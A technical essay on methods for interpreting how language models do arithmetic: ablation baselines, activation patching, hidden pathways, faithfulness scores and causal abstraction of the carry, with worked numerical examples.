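A mean also depends on which prompts go into it. For example, replacing the state at "=" in "226 - 68 =" with an average over problems with all four operators removes information about the operator as well as the numbers. If the model represents each operator with its own direction, the average contains a quarter of each, a mixture that matches no real prompt. The model may then answer incorrectly because it has lost the operator, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the ablated part does numerical work.

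Averaging over subtractions alone avoids this. If the experimenter also fixes the first operand and varies only the second, the average leaves 226 on its circles and moves 68 and the result towards the centres of theirs. The resulting state is more natural, but the test is narrower, because a part that carries only the first operand will look unimportant when the replacement still contains 226.

The context-aware ablation of Mamidanna and colleagues replaces the state at a position with its average over prompts that have the same operator and the same token at that position. Heads can't read later positions, so at the first operand, 226, the average equals the real state and the ablation changes nothing. At "68" it removes any information that has arrived from 226, and at "=" it removes information about both numbers. Where the early layers have moved no information about the particular operands,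 the average equals the real state, so the ablation doesn't create an unusual state.

Four alternatives scored zero, and a researcher who had tried only these would have wrongly concluded that Llama 3 8B must combine its operands in the first 15 layers. The first copied the raw token vectors to the end of the blocked layers, and the second averaged over random tokens. The third let each token attend only to itself and the marker at the start of the prompt, and the fourth processed each token by itself after that marker. Mamidanna and colleagues attribute the first two failures to unnatural states. They think the other two failed because the tokens missed background computation that depends on the form of the problem but not on its numbers.

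Another of their results fits this explanation. Cutting attention to the uninformative start marker severely hurt the model's performance. A head's attention weights across all positions must add up to 1, so cutting one position forces the head to put more weight on the others. That probably disturbs the network without deleting any information about 226 or 68.

In the other result, the model did worse on A - B + C and A - B - C when Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the operands and operators in layer 13 alone. Yet their restricted network, in which no operand-specific information can pass between tokens in layer 13, kept 99.5% of the correct answers on A - B - C. They do not resolve this discrepancy. Layer 13 may bring information about the operators to the last position, in which case cutting the attention would remove it, while the restricted network's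 context-aware average would keep it.

They also checked whether the restricted network had found an unnatural shortcut. The logit lens showed the right answer emerging at about the same depth, around layer 24, and in similar components in the restricted and intact networks. This is reassuring, but the check is coarse because it only measures whether the right answer is among the top three candidates.

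### Harmless and harmful departures

Patching takes its values from real prompts, but Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this usually doesn't prevent it from creating unnatural states. In their simplest case, the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point, $(r, 0)$, with the second coordinate of its topmost point, $(0, r)$, gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$, or about $1.41r$, from the centre.

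More generally, this kind of copying always stays within a set of states only if the set already contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. Among convex sets, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by patching them one at a time, so each neuron was a coordinate in this sense. The proof doesn't establish how far a patch goes outside the natural states, and for one neuron among 14,000 the distance may be tiny.

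Grant and colleagues also measured the departure for three methods in Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters. One method added the average difference between two conditions. The second passed activations through a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds them from a small number of learned features, and the third was a version of DAS. In each case they compared the cloud of altered states with the natural one by the average distance one would have to move the points to turn one cloud into the other. This distance was larger than between two sets of natural states for all three methods. (Steering at ten times the normal radius, which Feucht and colleagues needed, is a more drastic departure by design.)

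They stress that such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to $h$ doesn't change the result. Later layers may also use only the sign of a signal. On the circle of period 2, even numbers are at 1 and odd numbers are at -1. A patch that left an even number at 1.4 would create an unnatural state, but the extra 0.4 would have no effect if later layers used only the sign.

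The harmful kind activates a *hidden pathway*, a route through the network that is silent on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct one in a network with four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. If the outputs add up to more than zero, the network answers A, and otherwise B. Each class has two natural inputs:

| State | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
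|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B moved towards A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B moved towards A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of the two As | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

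To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5). This works for both B inputs, which appears to confirm that the added direction is how the network represents A. For the first input, however, the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which never fires on a natural input, so that success is not evidence of how the network recognises A.

The last row, which follows from the same weights, shows the average of the two genuine A states. This average scores zero, so the network classifies it as B. Mean ablation can therefore produce a state that the later units misclassify, even when the average is taken only over states from the correct class.

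An intervention's departure from natural states can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives A in one range of contexts and a third answer, C, in another. Natural inputs wouldn't give C in that second range. In arithmetic, an intervention could seem valid on "226 - 68 =" and fail in a word problem for reasons unrelated to how the model subtracts. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions depart from natural states and testing them in several contexts.

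Grant and colleagues also propose training DAS to keep the patched states close to natural states with the same intended values. Arithmetic offers good targets for this. If a swap is supposed to turn 226 - 68 into 500 - 68, the experimenter can run "500 - 68 =" and compare the states. In a Llama model, a mild version of this training reduced the departure from natural states without lowering the success rate. In a small synthetic task, it also helped the learned subspace work on new classes. But as they acknowledge, a hidden pathway could still be active even when the departure is smaller.

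### Right answers by the wrong route

Nobody knows in advance which successful interventions on a real model depend on hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit fires only when the state at a late layer goes further in some direction than it does on any test prompt, so the pathways are inactive on ordinary prompts and can't change the answers. After an intervention, Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off and see whether the new answer remains. If it doesn't, the intervention had produced the right answer through a planted pathway.

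Their tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she", not arithmetic. They added the name task for models without planted pathways. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations.

The altered state's distance from natural ones, the obvious warning sign, did not reliably distinguish wrong-route successes from genuine ones. Liu and Chen measured how often a wrong-route success was rated as farther from natural states than a genuine one, where guessing would give 50%. For the distance to the nearest natural state, and for a related measure that Grant and colleagues use, the figure was between 21% and 46% in every model on the pronoun task and never exceeded 62% on either task. Wrong-route successes were often closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision,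 while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The perfect 8 made from a 2 and a 7 is a simple example of a meaningless patch producing a natural-looking point.

A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen first record the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts with the same output. They then repeat the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears:

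$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ D - D_{\text{clamped}})}{D_{\text{typical}}}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution, $D$ is the answer's lead in logits after the intervention, $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is its lead with the neurons held in range, and $D_{\text{typical}}$ is the median lead on ordinary prompts. If a patch gives 432 a lead of 4 over 158, clamping cuts that lead to 1, and the typical lead is 5, then HPC is 0.6.

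When the planted pathways drove single neurons out of their normal range, this test ranked wrong-route successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time. These cases were fairly easy because the test is designed to detect out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen made a harder version by spreading the pathway over 128 neurons and keeping each within its range, so only the combination was unnatural. In the three larger models, the figure fell to between 39% and 70%. First moving the activity towards nearby natural patterns raised it to between 73% and 85% in most cases, but the figure stayed at chance on the pronoun task in Qwen.

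On a number circle, an abnormal combination of coordinates can be hard to catch. Both coordinates of (1, 0.951) lie within their normal range of -1 to 1, so checking each one separately would miss the problem. Checking the ten digit neurons from the earlier example would catch it, because the neuron for 1 fires at 0.47 at that point but never exceeds 0.1 on a real digit.

DAS was especially prone to using the wrong route, because it is optimised to find any direction that produces the desired answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the easily detected kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. For agreement in GPT-2, the share was 7% or less, probably because the model's own signal was strong there. Penalising unnatural downstream activity in GPT-2 reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under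 5%. A high DAS score in arithmetic therefore needs support from other evidence, whichever side is right in the related dispute over illusions in subspace patching.

These figures show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how common such pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Qwen showed no such cases when averaged in the same way, but when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the main signal, about 30% of its few successes on agreement depended on out-of-range activity. They call these cases candidates because nobody can confirm the diagnosis without a planted pathway.

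The low rate in unmodified models is encouraging for ordinary patching, but it is weak evidence about combinations. On the planted pathways that kept every neuron in range, the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of wrong-route successes. The results also vary between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 to 66.

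The test would be worth using on arithmetic because it clamps MLP neurons at the final position, where Llama 3 8B seems to produce its answers. But it requires ordinary prompts with the same output, and arithmetic problems have hundreds of possible outputs, while the pronoun task has two. With only 143 subtractions giving 158, for example, the estimated range of each neuron would be rough.

### How far apart the two prompts should be

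An experimenter can patch the donor's value into the original run and see how much this weakens the original answer, or patch the original value into the donor run and see how much this restores the original answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that losing the answer shows that the part's original value was necessary, and regaining it shows that the value was sufficient.

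Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two effects differ by an interaction between the part and the rest of the network. Write $Y$ for the score of the original answer, with the source of the part's value as the first index and the source of everything else as the second ($o$ for original, $d$ for donor). The interaction is

$$I = (Y_{oo} - Y_{do}) - (Y_{od} - Y_{dd})$$

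The first bracket is the loss in the original run, and the second is the gain in the donor run.

For example, a neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies a gate reading by an up reading. Suppose the readings are 3 and 4 on the original prompt and 1 and 2 on the donor. Patching the donor's gate reading into the original run lowers the product from 12 to 4, a loss of 8. Patching the original gate reading into the donor run raises the product from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. The interaction is the difference between the loss and the gain, 4, which equals $(3-1) \times (4-2)$, the change in one reading times the change in the other.

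Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the interaction is at most the distance the part moves between the two prompts, times the distance everything else moves, times the greatest curvature of the later computation. It is zero if either distance is zero or if the later layers act linearly between the two prompts. Multiplication is nonlinear, so if a model adds by multiplying sines and cosines, interactions are part of the mechanism and no choice of prompts should remove them all.

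The two directions agreed when the prompts were similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their effect in each direction. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.996. Their task closest to arithmetic, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year, gave a correlation of 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the much larger GPT-2 XL. In the name task, one of the name movers, L9H9, had the largest effect of all heads in one direction (2.58) but ranked twelfth in the other (0.29).

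Donors should not always be close to the original, because close prompts can hide parts of the model that work only in context. For example, GPT-2 small has four heads that help to detect a repeated name. If the donor only swaps the two names, a name is repeated in both prompts, and none of the four heads ranks in the top 26. If the donor contains three different names, one of the four ranks second.

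For arithmetic, it isn't even clear what "close" means. The table gives the distance that a number moves on circles of radius 1 when it changes by various amounts:

| Change in the number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

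Changing 226 to 227 barely changes the number's size but moves it to the opposite side of the parity circle. Changing 226 to 326 moves it far along the line of sizes but doesn't change its position on any of the four circles. A part that handles the size of the result would therefore seem to do almost nothing if "227 - 68 =" were the only donor, as would the parts that handle the last digit if the only donor were "326 - 68 =".

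Interpretation also depends on whether the donor changes one operand or both. If a head carries the first operand and the donor shares the second, the second can't contribute to the interaction. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the test can't reveal how the two operands combine. A donor that changes both operands can reveal this, but the effects may differ greatly between the two directions. Using "21 + 17 =" as the donor for "226 - 68 =" also changes the operator, so a large interaction might have nothing to do with the numbers.

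Heimersheim and Nanda advise testing a range of donor prompts, because each gives different information. An arithmetic study could vary one operand at a time in steps of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, then vary both, and patch in both directions. If a neuron ranks highly only with distant donors and only in one direction, its importance depends on the state of the rest of the network, and averaging over random donors would hide that.

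## How the choice of score changes the verdict

Each of these interventions produces a new logit for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers have to reduce these logits to a single number before they can rank neurons or claim that a circuit works. Nikankin and colleagues used one formula to choose their arithmetic neurons and another to judge the circuit, and Naganna and colleagues adopted both. A few invented numbers show how each formula can mislead.

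### Ranking neurons by relative change

The patching effect is the average of two terms, the relative rise of the donor's answer and the relative fall of the original one. With $p$ for a probability before the patch and $q$ for the same probability afterwards, they are

$$\frac{q_{\text{donor}}}{p_{\text{donor}}} - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p_{\text{original}}}{q_{\text{original}}} - 1$$

Suppose the prompt is "226 - 68 =", whose correct answer is 158, and the donor prompt's answer is 38. If patching one neuron raises the probability of 38 from 0.000001 to 0.001 and cuts that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.45, the two terms are 999 and 1, and the effect is their mean, 500. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, although the model would still hardly ever answer 38. If patching another neuron cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.09, and the lost probability goes to 168, the terms are 0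 and 9, and the effect is 4.5. This neuron ranks far below the first, even though patching it makes the model answer 168.

Giving weight to the donor's answer is reasonable because almost any disturbance can make 158 less likely, while a rise in the probability of 38 suggests that the neuron carried information from the donor. But the size of the first term depends on how unlikely 38 was to begin with. If the probability of 38 had started at 0.0001 and ended at the same 0.001, the term would have been 9.

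Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters by using logits instead of probabilities in the formula. The most effective components stayed the same and only the scale of the effects changed. This is reassuring about the top of the ranking, but they ran the check only on attention heads and MLP layers, not on the single neurons they ranked later, where many candidates lie near the cut-off.

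Logits don't give the two answers equal weight either. The first neuron's effect corresponds roughly to the logit of 38 rising from 6 to 13 and that of 158 falling from 20 to 19.3, which makes the terms about 1.2 and 0.04. The enormous values are gone, but the term for the donor's answer still dominates the score because both versions divide that answer's rise by a low starting value.

Averaging over prompts also distorts the ranking. A neuron with an effect of 500 on one prompt and 1 on the other 99 has an average of 5.99, so it outranks a neuron with an effect of 5 on every prompt. In the first stage of their search, Naganna and colleagues rank neurons by the mean plus one standard deviation, to favour effects that are "both high and consistent". But adding the standard deviation rewards inconsistency, so the first neuron would score 55.6 and the second 5. Their second stage uses the plain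 average, so this choice affects only which 2,000 neurons per layer reach the second stage.

### A wrong answer with a faithfulness of 0.72

To judge a circuit, Nikankin and colleagues divide the right answer's logit by the largest logit. Call this ratio $NL$. They use only prompts that the intact model gets right, so its ratio is always 1, and the faithfulness formula becomes

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{1 - NL(\varnothing)}$$

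Suppose 158 has a logit of 10 and 168 has the largest logit, 12, when only the circuit is left. With everything ablated, 158 has a logit of 4 and the largest logit is 10. The ratios of 158's logit to the largest are 0.83 and 0.4, so the faithfulness is 0.72. But the circuit still outputs 168, and gives 158 only about 14% of the probability it gives 168.

The value of 0.72 can change even when the model's predictions don't. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But the ratios become 110/112 and 104/110, and faithfulness drops to 0.67. Subtracting 9 from every logit instead would raise faithfulness to 0.89.

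As the added constant grows, the score approaches two thirds. This is the share of the gap between 158 and the top answer that the circuit closes, reducing it from 6 logits to 2. That share would be a better score because it doesn't depend on where zero lies.

Although a trained model's weights determine its logits, an ablation may shift them all by the same amount. If every logit were 5 higher when the circuit is run alone, its faithfulness would be 0.80 with the same predictions. Subtracting each run's average logit over the vocabulary from its logits would remove this problem.

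The faithfulness score depends on the fully ablated model as much as on the circuit. Once averages have replaced every head and MLP, only the token "=" is left at the last position, and it is the same in all problems. The model therefore produces the same logits for all of them, and some answers will happen to have high logits. Suppose the right answer is one of these, with a logit of 9 when the largest is 10. A circuit that gives the right answer a logit of 10 against 12, as before, now has a faithfulness of -0.67.

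In the experiments of Naganna and colleagues, the baseline that defines zero on this scale ablates all heads and MLP neurons, but the keep-only test leaves the heads and the early MLPs intact. If those parts alone raised the ratio from 0.4 to 0.7, a "circuit" with no late neurons would score 0.5 instead of zero. Their comparison with random neurons is therefore more informative than the distance from zero.

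### Reading the reported 0.96

Behind the average faithfulness of 0.96 for Nikankin and colleagues' first circuit in Llama 3 8B are scores of 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.96 for division and 0.90 for multiplication. (These four values average 0.95. Rounding could explain the difference, or the 0.96 may belong to a circuit that pools the heads of all four operators.)

Nikankin and colleagues call the normalised logit a proxy for accuracy and conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. But an average faithfulness of 0.96 over 100 prompts could come from 96 right answers and four no better than with everything ablated, or from 100 wrong answers. For example, the circuit could give a wrong answer the largest logit, 20, and the right answer 19.52 on every prompt. If the normalised logit is 0.4 with everything ablated, faithfulness is then 0.96 and accuracy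 is 0%.

The second case is unlikely in practice, and the circuit probably gets most additions and subtractions right. But its accuracy could be noticeably below 96%, particularly in multiplication. The score shows that the circuit keeps the right answer near the top even with so few heads remaining. Because the circuit includes every MLP, however, the score is much better evidence of which heads the model can do without than of how the MLPs calculate.

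### What other scores miss

Four other scores are common: the logit difference between the right answer and another answer, the right answer's probability, accuracy, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The last measures how far the ablated model's predictions $q$ have moved from the intact model's predictions $p$, over all tokens $t$:

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

To compare them, suppose that the intact model gives 158 a probability of 0.90, 168 one of 0.04, 159 one of 0.01 and a blank space 0.05. The donor's answer, 38, stays at 0.000001 throughout. Three different ablations could then have these results:

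| State of the model | Probability of 158 | Top answer | Logit lead of 158 over 38 | KL divergence | Faithfulness by normalised logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 158 | 13.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Off by ten (168 rises to 0.54) | 0.40 | 168 | 12.9 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Wrong last digit (159 rises to 0.51) | 0.40 | 159 | 12.9 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Less certain (the space rises to 0.35) | 0.60 | 158 | 13.3 | 0.27 | 1 |

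The last column assumes that the largest logit is 20 and the fully ablated model's ratio is 0.4. The two wrong answers score as highly as the circuits for addition and subtraction did.

The correct answer's logit lead over 38 hardly falls when the model answers 168 or 159 instead, because the calculation includes neither number's logit. Using 168 as the comparison would reveal the error of ten but not the wrong last digit. For addition, Rai and colleagues instead list every other number from 0 to 999 as a comparison. That avoids an arbitrary choice, but if they average all 999 logits, an increase of 2 in one wrong answer's logit raises the average by only 0.002.

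The probability of 158 drops to 0.40 in both cases, so it can be used to detect a problem but not to distinguish the two cases. It also changes very little when it is already close to 1. If 158 led its only serious rival by 10 logits and an ablation cut the lead to 8, its probability would fall from 0.99995 to 0.9997. A study of passive redundancy that relied on probabilities could therefore miss the ablated component's contribution.

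Accuracy registers both errors, but 168 and 159 get the same score, as would a nonsense word. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the loss of certainty in the last row.

KL divergence increases under all three ablations, including the one that only makes a blank space more likely. It is nearly the same for the two arithmetic errors. It also compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the right answer, so a circuit that corrected one of the model's mistakes would get a worse score for doing so.

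None of these numbers distinguishes an answer that is off by ten from one with a wrong last digit, a difference that matters for the dispute about mechanisms. If keeping only a certain set of neurons preserves the last digit but not the tens digit, the neurons outside that set probably help with the tens. Tallying the wrong answers from the existing runs would show this.

### Dividing first or averaging first

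The faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers compute a ratio for each prompt and then average, or average first and then divide. Suppose that on one prompt the intact model is 10 logits above the ablated baseline and the circuit is 9 above it, while on a second prompt the intact model is only 0.5 above the baseline and the circuit is 1.5 above it. The ratios are 0.9 and 3, which average to 1.95. Averaging the logits first gives 5.25 divided by 5.25, or 1, which looks perfect. Neither figure shows that the circuit fell 1 logit short of the intact model on the first prompt and overshot it by 1 on the second.

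Faithfulness scores can be well above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence. The circuit favoured one reading far more strongly than the full model did, so the score can't be read as the percentage of the behaviour that the circuit explains. When the researchers added more features to their circuits, the scores approached 1 slowly and unevenly, so adding a genuine part of the mechanism can move the score away from 1.

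Rai and colleagues found that 125 of their 817 scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1. In one variant of the box task, the ablated model performed almost as well as the full model, so the score's denominator, the difference between the two, was close to zero. Scores from two random resamples of the same test prompts could then differ by about 122 percentage points. For addition, the corresponding difference was 1.3 to 3.1 points.

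Scores for individual prompts can also show a pattern that an average hides. Rai and colleagues grouped addition prompts by which connections seemed to matter, then found a circuit for each group. One circuit worked on sums of two and of three numbers, while another worked only on sums of two. But a circuit found directly from two-number sums averaged 0.90 on three-number sums, as high as the circuit found from three-number sums. The group circuits came from fewer prompts, which may partly explain the difference.

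### When the baseline is another problem

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warned that small, seemingly reasonable changes in how researchers ablate a model often change faithfulness scores significantly. It examined circuits for the name task, for completing Python documentation, and for recalling which sport an athlete plays. It did not examine arithmetic, but the same concern applies there because the replacement value in the formula affects both the circuit's result and the baseline it is measured against.

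The choice of baseline alone can change faithfulness a lot. Suppose the intact model's logit for the right answer, 27, is 10 higher than its logit for the donor's answer, 18, and the circuit's is 2 higher. If the two logits are equal in the ablated baseline, faithfulness is 2/10, or 0.2. If the baseline is instead the model's run on the donor problem, where 18 leads by 10, faithfulness is (2 + 10)/20, or 0.6. With this second baseline, a circuit that gives 27 and 18 equal logits scores 0.5.

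*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses the second kind of baseline. One of its tasks pairs three-number problems such as 2 * 12 + 3 and 13 - 4 + 9. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit made of the top 2.5% of connections scored 0.60 on this task. If the model is about equally sure of its answers to the two problems, the circuit preserves only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right answer.

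A higher faithfulness score also does not mean better arithmetic, because faithfulness measures how closely a circuit agrees with the full model. A circuit can score almost perfectly even when the model is usually wrong. The full model got 90.8% of these problems right but only 36.8% of a set of word problems, and the circuit for the word problems still scored 0.99.

### The right first token

Kisako and colleagues used only the first token of the answer to find and score these circuits. This is harmless when the whole answer is one token, but Qwen splits numbers into digits. The answers 158, 168 and 159 all begin with "1", so a first-token score can miss both an error of ten and a wrong last digit.

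To see how much this mattered, they rescored the same Qwen3-8B circuits on complete answers. For each answer they averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, then subtracted the same average for the donor's answer:

$$m_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \frac{1}{|y'|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y'|} \ln p(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i})$$

Here $y$ is the right answer to problem $x$, and $y'$ is the donor's answer. For arithmetic in words, where the model must give answers such as "twenty-seven", the results barely changed. But the circuit for that task did worse than before when Kisako and colleagues applied it to converting expressions between digits and words.

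The biggest change came in a task that asks which part of an expression to calculate first. For "6 + 2 * 5" the right answer is "2 * 5", but a first-token score only measures whether the model prefers "2" to "6". A circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" scored 0.35 on this measure, compared with 0.57 for the task's own circuit, and two other language circuits scored 0.31. In their main charts, Kisako and colleagues divide each score by that of the task's own circuit, which turns 0.35 into 0.61 and makes the pronoun circuit look more useful. All three language circuits did worse when scored on complete answers. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a whole subexpression is harder to get right than its first token.

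They did not rescore ordinary arithmetic in digits, the case that matters most here. The whole-answer formula also has a weakness, because it averages log-probabilities over tokens and assumes that the earlier tokens were right. If a circuit gives "1", "5" and "8" a probability of 0.9 each, it will produce 158 only 73% of the time, but its average log-probability will be the same as for a one-token answer with a probability of 0.9.

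### Other phrasings and longer sums

Rai and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a circuit's score survives a change of problem. They found separate circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for sums of two numbers, sums of three, and three phrasings in words, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?". Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. They then tested circuits on one another's prompts:

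| Circuit found on | Tested on | Faithfulness | Score of the target's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | Three numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Three numbers | Two numbers | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Two numbers | First phrasing in words | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| First phrasing in words | Two numbers | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| One phrasing in words | Another phrasing | 0.96 to 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.00 |

The circuits are interchangeable by these scores. Two of the five pairs counted as transferring in only one direction, but the shortfalls on the addition task were at most about three percentage points. In the box task, changing which box the question asked about could produce a shortfall of 66 percentage points.

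The circuits look much less alike when compared by their connections. The overlap (intersection divided by union) was 0.36 between the circuits for two and three numbers, and 0.35 between the circuits for two numbers and the first phrasing in words. For circuits of equal size, this means they share just over half their connections. The overlap between the circuits for the phrasings in words was 0.51 to 0.56. For comparison, Rai and colleagues report an overlap of 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of the same set of prompts, and 0.026 for random circuits.

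A researcher could thus report that the model adds two and three numbers with different circuits after comparing connections, or with a single circuit after comparing faithfulness. The shared half of the connections may account for most of the faithfulness, or the model may have several sets of connections that are each sufficient, as in passive redundancy. Testing the shared connections alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

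The method for finding the circuits also affects the verdict. With a cruder estimate of each connection's importance, the two-number circuit scored 0.83 on three-number sums, eight points below the three-number circuit's 0.91. The table shows no loss for the same comparison.

The high scores also don't show that the circuit can work out what a question means, because Rai and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with those from another addition problem in the same format. For example, the replacement for "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" comes from a question such as "What is the addition of 31 and 12?". The activations outside the circuit therefore still carry the information that this is an addition problem in words, and the circuit only has to supply what is specific to 20 and 40. The scores support a shared route for the operands across phrasings, but leave open whether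 the model understands the different phrasings in the same way.

### What a study should report with its score

For a reader to interpret the faithfulness of an arithmetic circuit, the study should give:

- The formula and the values that went into it, for the intact model, the circuit and the ablated baseline. A score of 0.72 is much easier to judge next to logits of 10 and 12.
- The replacement value, the prompts behind it, and every part that the test left intact. The score of an empty circuit under the same conditions shows where zero really is, and random circuits of the same size show what is easy to achieve.
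- The number of right answers, and a breakdown of the wrong ones into errors of ten, wrong last digits and others.
- The scores of individual prompts, or at least their spread, along with the order of averaging and dividing and the variation under resampling.
- For answers of several tokens, how often the model produces the whole answer when it has to generate every token itself.
- The share of problems that the researchers excluded because the intact model got them wrong.

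An entry for subtraction, with invented figures, might read: "We kept six heads and all MLPs, and set the other heads to their averages over all four operators. The circuit got 91 of 100 answers right, compared with 100 for the intact model and none with everything ablated. Six of the nine errors were off by exactly ten." A result in this form would show readers how well the circuit works and which part of the calculation it is missing.

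## Whether swapping in a carry shows that the model uses one

Even a faithfulness score reported in full doesn't show which steps a circuit performs. To test for a particular step, a researcher can take an intermediate quantity from a proposed algorithm, swap it between two prompts, and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The carry is the obvious quantity to test for addition, because column addition requires it and adding by rotation around circles doesn't.

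### Column addition as a causal model

The prompt that the experimenter alters is called the *base*, and the prompt that supplies the new value is called the *source*. Here the base is 24 + 13 = 37, which has no carry, and the source is 28 + 17 = 45, which has one. Column addition works out a carry (1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and 0 otherwise), the last digit of the answer, and the rest of the answer. For the base, these are 0, 7 and 3. If the experimenter runs the algorithm on the base but sets the carry to 1, its value in the source, the last digit is still 7, but the tens digit becomes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the algorithm answers 47.

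This prediction is a good one to test because the likely mistakes would give different answers. Swapping in the source's whole answer would give 45, and swapping in only its last digit would give 35.

The *causal abstraction* framework turns such predictions into a definition. The researcher pairs each intermediate quantity of the algorithm with a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every base and source, swapping the quantity in the algorithm and swapping the paired part in the network lead to the same answer. This requires more than giving the same answers to ordinary problems, which a lookup table could also do.

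The paired part is rarely a single neuron, so researchers use DAS to look for it. Grant and colleagues write the swap in a general form. Let $h$ be the model's state at one layer and position, and $W$ an invertible matrix that rewrites the state in new coordinates. $D$ is a matrix with ones on the diagonal for the coordinates assigned to the carry and zeros everywhere else. The altered state is

$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,W h_{\text{base}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

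The experimenter rewrites both states in the new coordinates, takes the carry coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and converts the result back to get $\hat{h}$. The model then continues from $\hat{h}$. In the usual version of DAS, $W$ is a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles.

Training changes only $W$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p\left(c_k \mid x_k, \hat{h}_k\right)$$

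where $x_k$ is the base prompt of the $k$-th pair and $c_k$ the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap, such as 47. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

Any $W$ that makes the model answer 47 lowers this loss, whether or not the model uses the chosen coordinates as a carry when nobody intervenes.

### The carry in a benchmark

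Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the carry a test case in *MIB*, a public benchmark for interpretability methods. They used sums of two numbers of up to two digits, phrased in six ways, and discarded pairs of problems if the model got either one wrong. They searched every layer at two positions, the second number and the end of the prompt. For DAS, they gave the carry 16 dimensions.

They compared DAS with four simpler methods. Three of these select coordinates from a ready-made list, and the last swaps the whole state. The accuracies were:

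| What the swap exchanges | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, average layer | Gemma 2 2B, best layer | Gemma 2 2B, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 65% | 54% | 35% | 31% |
| Selected coordinates of the state | 58% | 47% | 43% | 33% |
| Selected principal components | 56% | 37% | 44% | 32% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 55% | 38% | 44% | 32% |
| Whole state | 45% | 35% | 35% | 29% |

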